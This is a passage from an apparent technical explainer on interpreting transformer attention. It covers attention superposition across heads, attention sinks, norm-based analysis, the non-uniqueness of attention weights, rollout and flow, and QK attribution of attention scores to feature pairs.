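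v_c and v_c′ are the directions that the pieces read from the residual stream, u_c^h and u_c′^h are what they write to head h's query and key, and R is the rotation for the distance between the positions. Only the middle factor differs between heads, so one pair of pieces can raise the same score in several heads or affect each head at a different distance.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* examines attention to the previous token in the model's second layer. Head 1.1 (numbering layers and heads from 0) puts about 60% of its attention there, and several other heads in the layer also attend to recent tokens. One query piece and one key piece, both needed at more than 96% of positions, had a strong combined effect at short distances in most of the heads. Removing this query piece greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing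 any other single query piece had no distinguishable effect.

The heads may share this behaviour because together they can move more information. A single head with d_head = 128 could move only 128 of the 768 dimensions. This explanation fits the weak evidence that the heads read from distinct subspaces.

The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, line breaks and other boundaries. That pair contributes to the maps of most heads in the layer, at different ranges. Head 1.4 can attend to a boundary many tokens back, while head 1.2 attends only weakly, and only to very recent boundaries. The heads that attend to recent tokens therefore share at least one other function.

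### Does this confirm attention superposition?

When Luger and colleagues discussed attention superposition in May 2026, they wrote that "we have no confirmed example in a real LLM". The web version of Goodfire's paper appeared a day later, so the statement is probably not a verdict on it. Whether the previous-token case would change the answer depends on the standard:

| Standard | Previous-token attention |
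|---|---|
| Several heads share a behaviour and also take part in others | Met |
| The layer has more computations than the heads that share them | Not shown |
| The behaviour is hard to interpret from any one head but clear from several together | Not met |

Goodfire's paper uses the middle standard, reserving "attention head superposition" for layers that fit more computations into a group of heads than the group has heads. It describes its own findings only as computation distributed across heads. The second layer has 15 active query pieces and 48 active key pieces, which could form 720 pairs, but nobody has established how many of these pairs are separate computations.

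The last standard, from Luger and colleagues, excludes the heads that cooperate to track line widths, because each makes sense by itself. Previous-token attention fails for the same reason, since it is plain in the map of head 1.1. Luger and colleagues would also like to find a behaviour hidden in the weak activity of many heads, each of which seems to do something else when strongly active.

The features with negative weights on the previous token come closer to this standard, because no individual map could show them. But they come from a transcoder, which can fit a layer's output using computations the layer doesn't perform. To confirm such a feature, researchers would have to find the heads involved, show that their outputs cancel in the original model, and show that a later component uses what remains.

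### Found or created?

All of these methods look for descriptions with few active parts. If three heads do similar work, one unit that covers all three makes a shorter description than three separate units. The methods are therefore biased toward merging similar heads, whether or not the model combines their outputs in any special way.

Goodfire's method has the best protection against invented units. Suppose it split one real mechanism into many narrow pieces, each matched to a particular kind of text, and marked only one as needed at a time. Training would penalise this split, even though it would look efficient. The model's output should stay the same whether the unneeded pieces are on or off, but turning on many of them at once would make the output too large and point it in the wrong direction. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original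 number, the number in use stayed about the same, whereas transcoders given more features used more of them.

The method also finds pieces that act mostly through one head. One query piece responds to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and directs attention to earlier words such as "it" and "there". Its effect is mostly in head 1.3, with a little in head 1.5 and almost none elsewhere. If the method merged heads automatically, this piece should be spread as widely as the one for recent tokens.

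The decomposition is approximate. Removing random combinations of pieces that the method marked as unneeded raised the model's prediction error from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. Removing combinations found by a short search for damaging ones did limited harm, but a longer search found combinations whose removal made the output almost unrelated to the original. Some of the pieces marked as unneeded must therefore matter.

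More basically, the ablation cannot distinguish one mechanism spread across five heads from five similar mechanisms that read the same direction, since removing the shared piece would disable all five heads either way. The shared direction may be only weak evidence of a single mechanism, because the two pieces are needed at nearly every position and so probably read something close to a constant. With rotary position embedding, a constant query and a constant key are enough to produce attention that depends only on distance. Heads that need such a constant could all take it from the same direction, even if they have nothing else in common.

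The size of the units is also uncertain. Luger et al. suspect that no sum of heads with d_head = 1 could approximate every real head well, and suggest that many attentional features might need between two and six dimensions, or nearly as many as a whole head. He et al. found that their replacement became much worse when they narrowed its queries and keys. When Jermyn et al. grouped their features by the heads they used, the groups ranged smoothly from small to large, with no natural cutoff.

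Luger and colleagues propose trying transcoders and similar methods on a few early heads that researchers already understand. The line-width head would be a useful test, because its three behaviours are easy to recognise and should appear as three separate units. If a method also found parts of those behaviours in other heads, researchers could remove those parts from the original model and check whether the behaviours changed.

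## What an attention weight measures

Most descriptions of a head, or of a narrower piece of one, start from its attention weights. If a head gives a word a weight of 0.7, it is tempting to conclude that the model's output depends largely on that word. That conclusion treats four different quantities as one:

| Quantity | What it is | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | The share of a head's attention that a position receives | Read it from the attention map |
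| Contribution | The vector that the head adds because of that position | Multiply the weight by the transformed value |
| Influence of the original word | How much that vector depends on the word that stood there in the text | Trace information back through earlier layers |
| Effect on the output | How much the model's prediction depends on that vector | Change the vector and run the rest of the model |

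A position can rank first on one of these and last on another.

### Weight and contribution

With t_j = x_j W_V W_O as the transformed value that the OV circuit takes from position j, the formula for a head becomes

head output at i = Σ_j A_ij t_j

Each term is one position's contribution, and its length is the attention weight times the length of t_j. Suppose a head attends to three positions as follows:

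| Position | Attention weight | Length of transformed value | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

Position 1 gets most of the attention but contributes the least. Position 2 contributes more than eight times as much with less than a third of the weight.

In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) proposed norm-based analysis, which measures the length of each contribution instead of the weight alone. They applied it to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. In an average head, the standard deviation of the transformed values' lengths was 22% of their mean, so weights and contributions usually differ somewhat. In the most variable head, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

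The largest disagreement concerned the marker that BERT's input format places after each passage. Clark and colleagues had found that many heads give this marker very large weights, even though changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions. They suspected that a head attends to the marker when the head has nothing to add. The norms support this suspicion. Across all heads, the marker's weight and the length of its transformed value had a rank correlation of −0.69 (−1 would mean exactly opposite orders), so the marker tended to get more attention where it had less to contribute. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

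Common words had shorter transformed values too. A word's frequency rank correlated at 0.75 with the length of its transformed value, but only at 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT therefore reduces the contribution of words like "the" in a way that its attention maps do not show. Kobayashi and colleagues also used a German–English translation model to pair German words with English ones, and the pairs were more accurate when based on contributions than on weights.

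A contribution's effect also depends on its direction, which its length doesn't capture. Two long contributions in opposite directions can cancel, and a long contribution has no effect if nothing later in the model depends on its direction. In the example above, suppose that the next token's logit depends on a single direction, that position 3's contribution lies along it, and that the other two contributions are perpendicular to it. Position 3 then accounts for all of the head's direct effect on that logit, even though it has the smallest weight of the three. Norm-based analysis gives a better measure of the size of each contribution than the weights do, but finding a contribution's effect on the model's output still requires analyzing the rest of the model.

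### Attention sinks

BERT's marker is an attention sink, a position that receives a large share of attention from many other positions although its content seems to matter little. In decoders the sink is usually the first token, which is often a special marker for the beginning of the text. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that in a typical prompt almost 80% of the attention in Llama 3.1 405B goes to that marker. They also found that heads with an average weight of at least 0.8 on the marker made up 46% of all heads in the 8B model, 73% in the 70B model and 78% in the 405B model.

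One explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to move must still attend somewhere. If it attends to a position whose transformed value is close to zero, it adds almost nothing. Barbero and colleagues show this in a first-layer head of Gemma 7B, which attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-text marker. Of the value vectors they plotted, the marker's was the shortest and the apostrophe's the longest, so the head works like an "if–else" rule whose default is to add almost nothing.

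A small value is the only way for a sharply focused head to stay silent. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a bound on it. If a head puts a weight of at least 1 − ε on a sink and its output is no longer than δ, then the sink's value can be no longer than

(δ + ε V_max) / (1 − ε)

where V_max is the length of the longest value. With a weight of 0.9 and no output at all, the sink's value is at most 0.1/0.9, or 11%, of the longest.

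Barbero and colleagues suggest another reason why models may form so many silent heads. Every attention layer mixes information between positions, and in a deep model with a long text, repeated mixing can make the vectors at different positions too similar to be useful. Heads that attend to a sink slow this down. As this explanation predicts, small models they trained on texts of 128 tokens formed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer texts formed many, though prediction error was similar.

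Their more direct test is harder to interpret. They changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and found that the change spread much further through the model's vectors when they left out the beginning-of-text marker. But leaving it out may damage the model. In one of their small models, which had always seen the marker first in training, removing it raised the prediction error from 2.69 to 7.56. If Gemma depends on its marker in the same way, that damage could explain some of the extra spread.

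### How the first token becomes a sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace how this happens in models of the Llama and Qwen families:

1. Because of the causal mask, the first token can attend only to itself. Each early attention layer therefore applies the same fixed linear map to it in every text, which pushes its vector towards a particular direction.
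2. One or two early feed-forward layers respond to that direction by writing enormous numbers, often in the thousands, to a few entries of the vector. Researchers call these massive activations.
3. Before each later attention layer, normalisation divides the vector by its length. The few huge entries determine that length, so all the others shrink to almost nothing, and the result is nearly the same whatever the first token was.
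4. The first token's key is then nearly constant too, and a head can learn queries that match it by default.

In the seven models tested, at least 98% of vocabulary entries produced massive activations when placed first, so the position matters far more than the word.

Massive activations can produce attention sinks, but sinks can also form without them. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with a second normalisation step after each layer. The largest activation fell from 3,818 to 520, but the share of attention sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) held the massive entries at ordinary values in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, and concluded that the causal link between massive activations and sinks depends on the architecture.

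If a sink works as an off switch, heads should stop using sinks when they have another way to switch off. Sun and colleagues tested this with gates, which scale down a head's output depending on the current residual vector. Sinks largely disappeared, with little increase in prediction error. By contrast, *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) found that removing sinks completely made performance worse, while moderately weakening them improved it. The difference may be that Sun and colleagues' models had gates from the start of training and so never came to rely on sinks.

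Some attention sinks do affect a model's output. Fesser and colleagues studied vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In DINOv2, one group of sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting these to zero changed little. Another group had value vectors of ordinary length and added almost the same vector at every position. Removing their contribution changed the model's final vectors substantially. The two groups look alike in an attention map, where each sink appears as a vertical stripe.

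Fesser and colleagues call the second kind a broadcast, though it may not carry information about the image. When they replaced the sink's value with its value from a different image, the final vectors changed much less than when they inserted an ordinary value. In the heads they tested, the sink therefore seems to add something closer to a fixed offset.

*BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process both images and text, cites research arguing that sinks carry global information that shapes the output. In a decoder, a fixed marker at the start cannot carry information about the particular text, because it attends only to itself and its vector is the same every time. Only the amount of attention it gets can vary. Later sinks, on punctuation or image patches, can pick up information from what came before.

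A large weight on the first token is therefore an unreliable sign that a head is inactive, and an inactive head may not put a large weight there. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared twelve ways of identifying inactive heads in 14 models. For each input, they set the outputs of the chosen heads to zero and measured the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. On average, they could remove more than 12% of heads and stay within one percentage point of the original accuracy. The best criterion for most models was the length of a head's output compared with the average in its layer. Looking only for attention to the first token would have missed more than 7% of the inactive heads, for instance because a head can spread its attention over several positions whose values are all small.

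### Different weights, same output

Even if every value has an ordinary length, a head's output may not reveal which weights produced it. Take a head with d_head = 1, so that each value is a single number, and three positions with values 0, 1 and 2. These three sets of weights all give the same result:

| Weights | Head output |
|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1 |
| (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) | 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1 |
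| (0.5, 0, 0.5) | 0.5 × 2 = 1 |

A reader of the attention map would conclude that the head attends mainly to the middle position in the first case and not at all to it in the last. Later layers receive only the output, which is the same in both cases, so the difference in weights cannot affect them.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, show that this happens whenever a text is long enough. Stack the transformed values as the rows of a matrix T, with one row per position, and let a be one position's row of weights, so that the head's output is aT. If c is a row of changes with cT = 0, then

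(a + c)T = aT + cT = aT

The rows c that satisfy this form the left null space of T. Its size follows from a count of dimensions. A head's values span at most d_head directions, so the null space has at least n − d_head dimensions. The new weights must also sum to 1, so the changes must sum to 0, which costs at most one more dimension. That leaves at least

n − d_head − 1

independent ways to change the weights without changing the output. In the example, this is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the single way is to move along (1, −2, 1). For BERT, with d_head = 64 and a text of 128 tokens, it is 63. For a head with d_head = 128 that attends over 10,000 tokens, it is 9,871. (In a decoder, n is the number of positions up to and including the attending one, so positions near the start have no such freedom.)

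Attention weights must also stay non-negative. Brunner and colleagues point out that softmax weights are always above zero, so a small enough step in any of these directions keeps them above zero. But the requirement limits how far the weights can move. If a head puts nearly all its weight on one position, most changes would soon push some other weight below zero, so the alternatives may all look much like the original. The ambiguity therefore matters most for heads that spread their attention widely.

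*More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) points out that alternative weights should also be ones that a head's queries and keys could generate. Queries and keys have only d_head entries each, so the full table of attention scores has a rank of at most d_head, meaning that every row is a combination of at most d_head rows. The researchers took film reviews of 66 to 128 tokens and used Brunner and colleagues' method to build 1,000 alternative attention maps for each. Every map needed a score table of higher rank than the head could produce.

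This weakens the original result but doesn't overturn it. Bhardwaj and colleagues generated their alternatives at random, and a random table almost never has low rank, so they would probably have missed suitable alternatives even if many existed. They conclude that attention weights can still fail to be unique.

A more basic reply is that a trained model computes only one set of attention weights for a given text. Anyone with a copy of the model can read those weights directly, without inferring them from the head's output. The alternatives are weights that the model could have used but did not.

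The weights a head used provide information that its output alone does not. Suppose the middle value in the example changes from 1 to 3 while the weights stay fixed. With weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), the output rises from 1 to 2.2. With (0.5, 0, 0.5), it stays at 1. A weight is the rate at which the head's output changes with the value at that position, so two attention maps with the same output can still describe different dependences. But because of the null space, the output does not uniquely determine where its information came from. Brunner and colleagues offered their proof as theoretical support for experiments that had constructed "adversarial" attention weights, which look very different from a model's own but leave its prediction almost unchanged.

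A correction called effective attention subtracts the part of the weights that lies in the null space. In BERT, this removed the peak of attention to the passage marker in the middle layers, which agrees with the norm-based analysis. Changing the weight on a position whose value is zero doesn't affect the output, so effective attention gives that position no weight. The corrected weights can be negative, however, so they can't be read as shares of attention.

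### Why a position is not a word

Attention maps label each row and column with a token, but from the second layer on, heads read vectors that already combine information from several tokens, as in the "Anna says she" example.

Brunner and colleagues estimated how much of this mixing occurs in BERT. They used gradients to measure how sensitive each vector was to each input token, then expressed the results as shares that sum to 1. The input token at a vector's own position had a median share of 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the last.

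In the last layers, a position's vector still carries information about its original word. The texts averaged 58 tokens, so an equal split would give each token less than 2% of the influence on a vector. In the last two layers, the token at a position was still the largest single influence on its vector about 70% of the time. A learned linear map also recovered the right token from the last layer's vectors in 93% of cases when choosing only among tokens in the same text. A vector can therefore identify its word reliably even when most of its content comes from other tokens. When a later head attends to that position, the attention map doesn't show which part of the vector the head uses.

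### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, offered two ways to trace attention back to the input words using only the attention maps. Both average the maps of all heads in a layer, then mix the average equally with the identity matrix I, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere:

Â = 0.5 A + 0.5 I

The identity matrix stands for the residual stream, through which each position keeps its own vector. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from the last layer to the first, Â_L … Â_2 Â_1. This multiplies the weights along each path from a position in the last layer to an input word, then adds up the results for all the paths between them. Attention flow treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes, so a path can carry no more than its smallest weight allows, and calculates the maximum flow from that position to each word.

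In an example with two layers and three words, position 2 in the first layer puts 0.9 of its attention on position 1 and 0.1 on itself, while positions 1 and 3 attend only to themselves. In the second layer, position 3 puts 0.8 on position 2 and 0.2 on itself. Averaging each layer's attention matrix with the identity matrix changes position 2's first-layer weights to 0.45 on position 1 and 0.55 on itself, and position 3's second-layer weights to 0.4 on position 2 and 0.6 on itself.

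| Input word | Second-layer attention from position 3 | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.22 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 | 0.6 |

The second-layer map gives word 1 zero weight, but rollout and flow both include the indirect route to it through position 2. Flow's scores do not sum to 1 as rollout's do, because flow calculates each word's maximum separately and can count the same connection more than once.

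Abnar and Zuidema tested both on a six-layer model that decides whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". To measure each word's real importance, they replaced it with a placeholder and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. The table shows the average rank correlation with that measure, where 1 would be the same order:

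| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the upper layers, rollout and flow are both a large improvement on raw attention. But the raw attention map of the first layer, where each position still represents a single word, did about as well as rollout and flow computed through the whole model. The advantage of rollout and flow nearly disappeared in a larger pretrained model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, where the last-layer correlations with a gradient-based measure were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

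Rollout and flow have the same problems as the attention weights they start from. They ignore the size of the values, so a sink with a value near zero counts in full. They fix the residual stream's share at one half in every layer, whatever its real size, and average heads that do different things. They also leave out the effect on the output. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which still uses rollout for a vision model, notes that rollout produces the same result whichever class the model favours. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) describes rollout as measuring propagation through attention, which it distinguishes from how the model's vectors change.

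In a decoder, every position can attend to the first tokens but few can attend to the last, so rollout and flow both favour early words without a correction, as Abnar and Zuidema foresaw. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative decoder and compared it with its own method, which changes attention to parts of the input and measures the effect on the output. At locating the relevant passage for a question, rollout had an average precision of 23.1, against 73.7 for *AtMan*'s method. *AtMan* did not test flow because it takes too much computation in large language models. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by 16 for flow and by 4 for rollout.

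### "Ivory" and "a"

An example from Claude Haiku 3.5 shows how much the information at a position can differ from the word there. Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends mostly between place names. In one text, it gave a weight of 0.87 from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the unrelated word "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

Part of the head's behavior was already known. It tends to attend from a place to something that doesn't belong with it. Each of 185 test sentences listed five cities as "all cities in" some country, but one of the five was foreign. The head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the others 98% of the time.

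The text with "Ivory" was about a trip to Zambia. When Luger and colleagues split the attention score into pairs of features, the strongest pair was an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" and a Zambian feature at "a". They traced the Zambian feature to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit that appeared earlier in the text. A head in an earlier layer had attended from "a" to that name and written Zambian features at "a", which is an example of K-composition. The place-name head was therefore comparing Ivory Coast with Zambia, at a position that happened to hold the word "a".

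To test this, the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with other names and measured the attention to "a":

| Name in the text | Attention weight on "a" |
|---|---|
| Ivory Coast | 0.87 |
| Zambia | 0.08 |
| Lusaka, the capital of Zambia | 0.10 |
| 51 other African countries (median) | 0.27 |

The drop for Zambia and Lusaka fits the explanation, since neither is out of place in a text about Zambia. The median for the other countries fits less well. It is three times the figure for Zambia but less than a third of the figure for Ivory Coast, even though those countries are as foreign to the story as Ivory Coast is. Something more specific to Ivory Coast must account for much of the original weight.

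Rollout could pass some of the attention on "a" back to "chikumbuso", but only after averaging the earlier head with every other head in its layer, and it would not show that the link concerned Zambia. Norm-based analysis would show how much the place-name head took from "a", but not that the information came from another word. Luger and colleagues needed the features at both positions to explain the weight. In their swaps, they measured attention but not the model's predictions, so the effect of the 0.87 weight on the next word remains unknown.

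## Why a head attends where it does

For "Ivory" and "a", Luger and colleagues split an attention score into pairs of features. This method came out of work on attribution graphs, which, like attention maps, did not explain why a head attended where it did.

### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a model reached one output on one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds these graphs by replacing a model's feed-forward layers with transcoders, so most nodes are features active on that prompt. An arrow between two features shows how much the first adds to the second. These amounts add up exactly only if every step between features is linear, and the softmax in attention is not. The researchers therefore keep the attention weights fixed at the values the model computed on that prompt, much as Elhage and colleagues did in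 their thought experiment.

The resulting graph shows what information moved between positions but not why. For example, one prompt describes happy visits to an Aunt Sally, then starts a sentence about times of sadness that breaks off after a second "Aunt". Claude Haiku 3.5 supplies the name "Sally". In the graph, arrows run straight from "Sally" features at the earlier token to the output "Sally". This in effect explains the output by saying that the model attended to "Sally", and leaves out the match between the two "Aunt" tokens.

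The same thing happened with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" back to option B but left out the step that identified 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts like these and call their graphs "essentially useless" for them.

Freezing attention can also make a word look unimportant when its main role is to direct attention. When the model completed the acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", the word "National" had almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect it acted mainly through the attention weights. Freezing attention is still in use because it greatly simplifies the analysis. *DifFRACT* (2026), for example, uses it to trace circuits in an image-generating model.

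### The score as a sum over pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill the gap with QK attribution. Leaving out the scaling, a head's attention score for positions i and j is

score = x_i W_QK x_jᵀ

This is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of the two residual vectors when the other is held fixed. A sparse autoencoder approximates each vector as a sum of feature directions:

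x_i = Σ_a f_a d_a + r_i,  x_j = Σ_b g_b d_b + r_j

Here f_a is how active feature a is at the attending position, g_b is how active feature b is at the attended position, and d_a and d_b are their directions. The remainders r_i and r_j contain a constant bias and whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. Multiplying out gives

score = Σ_a Σ_b f_a g_b (d_a W_QK d_bᵀ) + terms containing r_i or r_j

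The number in brackets depends only on the parameters and the two directions. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which derives the same expansion, calls it the pair's "attention potential". A pair adds to the score only when both of its features are active.

As an invented example, suppose that the second "Aunt" has two active features and "Sally" has two. The numbers in brackets in the headings are their activities, and the last factor in each cell is the pair's potential:

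| At "Aunt" | At "Sally": name of an aunt or uncle (3) | At "Sally": first name (1) |
|---|---|---|
| Title before a name (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 2 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.8 |
| Sadness (1) | 1 × 3 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 × (−0.2) = −0.2 |

A single pair contributes 3 of the total score of 3.6. Removing "name of an aunt or uncle" from the vector at "Sally" deletes the first column and lowers the score to 0.6. If the head can attend to only one other position, with a score of 2, the weight on "Sally" falls from 0.83 to 0.20.

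Real vectors have many more active features. With a hundred at each position, one attention score involves 10,000 feature pairs, so researchers sort the pairs by size and examine only the largest.

### Head loadings

An explanation of a head's attention is useful only if that head mattered for the output. Kamath and colleagues therefore calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow in an attribution graph, which they call its head loading. For a source feature s at position j and a target feature t at position i in the next layer, the loading of head h is

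a_s a_t (v_s W_OV^h v_tᵀ) A^h_ij

where a_s and a_t are the features' activities, v_s and v_t are their directions, and A^h_ij is the attention weight. The factor in brackets measures how well the head's OV circuit turns the source feature into the target feature. Suppose both activities are 1. A head with an attention weight of 0.9 and an OV factor of 0.1 has a loading of 0.09, while a head with a weight of 0.3 and an OV factor of 1 has a loading of 0.3. The head that attends less contributes more.

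The formula works only across a single attention layer. If two features are several layers apart, information can travel between them through chains of heads, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer, so that each arrow spans one layer. But arrows through the feed-forward layers are then no longer linear and may apply only to the prompt under study.

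### Two reasons to attend to "Sally"

Head loadings showed that a few heads carried "Sally" to the end of the "Aunt Sally" prompt. The largest feature pairs for these heads suggested that they attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues scaled down the "name of aunt/uncle" feature at "Sally", but only where those heads' QK circuits read it. The OV circuits could still have copied "Sally" if the heads had attended there. After this change, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic names for aunts. This is good evidence that the feature caused the heads to attend to "Sally", and that this attention caused the copying.

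The researchers had to change the feature's input in 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention of all the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many. They suspect self-repair, in which later heads begin attending to "Sally" when the original heads stop. Knowing why one head attends to a word may therefore not be enough to predict what happens when that reason disappears.

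Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name. They matched a "first name" feature at "Sally" with a "title preceding name" feature at "Aunt" and moved the information from "Aunt" to "Sally". In the simple induction circuit, a previous-token head moves information forward by attending one position back, whatever the words are. Here the content of the words seemed to matter too. But the analysis left out positional information, which the model would probably need if a text mentioned several people with titles.

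One attention weight can also have several independent causes. In a version with "Aunt Mary Sue", the model had to continue a second "Aunt Mary" with "Sue". "Mary" features matched "token after 'Mary'" features, and "name of aunt/uncle" features matched each other, but the two groups interacted little. The constant bias at the attending position also matched general name features, so these heads tend to attend to names whatever the context.

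### Correct answers and yellow bananas

In the multiple-choice question, the heads that carried the answer responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. Luger and colleagues describe the feature paired with it at the attending position as "about to say an answer to a multiple choice question", although an answer-selection head also attends to other relevant content in ordinary text. The bias also matched "correct answer", so these heads tend to attend to correct answers even without a multiple-choice question.

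Kamath and colleagues reduced the feature on option B and added it to option A or C, which changed the model's answer. They could not fully explain how the feature got there. It seemed to depend on features for 1945 and for the end of the war, but the autoencoders' errors hid most of the information arriving from other positions. QK attribution therefore explains why the heads chose option B once the feature had marked it as correct, but not how the model recognised the correct year.

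In another test, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. It answered "Yes", and it answered "No" when the question said red. In both cases, features at "banana" fed into the verdict, and they did not differ in any way that explained the two answers. The difference was in which heads carried them. Kamath and colleagues call one set "concordance heads" and the other "discordance heads":

| Feature pair | Concordance heads' score | Discordance heads' score |
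|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Raises it | Lowers it |
| Red and banana | Lowers it | Raises it |

The researchers replaced yellow with red in the heads' queries while the prompt still said yellow. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Scaling the output of one of these heads could also reverse the answer. Changing "No" to "Yes" through concordance heads took a stronger intervention than changing "Yes" to "No" through discordance heads. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, while a single discordance head can be enough to reject it.

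The same heads distinguished "18+5=23" from "18+6=23", using a feature for numbers that are 5 apart. Neither task gave clear evidence that the model first worked out the right answer and then compared it with the stated one. The comparison seems to happen in the attention score, which is high for one set of heads when the two parts fit and high for the other set when they don't. A graph with frozen attention would therefore leave out the main step.

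In the French prompt for the opposite of "petit" (small), a limited group of heads turned features for small into features for large. Inhibiting the "opposite" features at the attending position made the model predict synonyms of "petit" instead of "grand" (large). *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) found a similar step from "large" to "small" in a model that was trained further to make its attention sparse.

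### Starting from a chosen feature

QK attribution needs a sparse autoencoder, and its results depend on the features that the autoencoder happens to learn. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, start from a property that the researcher chooses. They collect queries and keys that match on this property, and others that don't, while keeping everything else as similar as possible. For each query q and key k, both written as rows, they form the table qᵀk of all products of one query entry and one key entry. Then they subtract one average table from the other:

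ΔC = average of qᵀk when the property matches − average of qᵀk when it does not

Patterns common to both cases cancel. Singular value decomposition of ΔC gives the directions in the queries and keys that carry the property.

The first test of the method used a single head trained to match two known properties. The method recovered the right number of dimensions for each property when d_head was large enough to hold both. When d_head was too small, the head compressed the properties into overlapping directions, and the method no longer separated them properly.

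Some heads in Llama 3.1-8B pick out items of a requested category from a list. For each of five categories, such as fruits and animals, they needed only one direction. Swapping the components along these directions between the keys of two items moved only some of the attention from one item to the other, so the heads must also use something else.

Another task listed nine objects in labelled boxes and asked which box held one of them. Heads could find the box by the object's place in the list, which took up two or three dimensions, or by the object's identity, which took up nine or ten. Changing both moved most of the attention to a different box. Because the attention score is linear in the query, Lee and colleagues could divide it into a part due to order, a part due to identity, and an unexplained part. In one example, order raised the score of one wrong box and identity raised the score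 of another. These errors might not be visible in the attention weights.

This measures how much the chosen properties leave unexplained, but it can't identify a property that nobody thought to test. If two properties share directions, the result also depends on which one the researchers separate out first.

### Starting from earlier components

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, split the score into contributions from the earlier heads and feed-forward layers that wrote the attended vector. Their method, UNPACK, holds the query fixed, calculates what each component adds to the score of every position, and takes the standard deviation of those amounts across positions. A component that adds 5 to every score gets zero, because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax's output. To trace whole paths, UNPACK works backwards from the output,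 dividing credit among earlier components through keys, queries and values.

On the name task in GPT-2 small, Chen and colleagues recovered three links that Wang and colleagues had found by intervening on the model:

| Link | Found in | Median rank of the best expected head |
|---|---|---|
| S-inhibition heads to the queries of name movers | 100% | 1 |
| Duplicate-token heads to the values of S-inhibition heads | 95% | 1 |
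| Previous-token heads to the keys of induction heads | 98% | 3 |

UNPACK needs only one run of the model and no autoencoder, but its ranks compare heads only within the type of composition that earlier research identified. Without that filter, feed-forward layers and early heads accumulate large scores because many paths pass through them. The results also show which component supplied the information, but not what the information was.

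### Competition within the softmax

All these methods split the attention score, but a position's attention weight also depends on the scores of other positions. Suppose a head gives position B a score of 2 and the only other position a score of 0. B then gets a weight of 0.88. Adding a position A with a score of 5 lowers B's weight to 0.05, even though the feature pairs for B are the same.

A head could attend to A when A is present and to B otherwise. Luger and colleagues acknowledge that such a rule "would be invisible" to them because they examined one pair of positions at a time. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the feature pairs for every competing position, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones.

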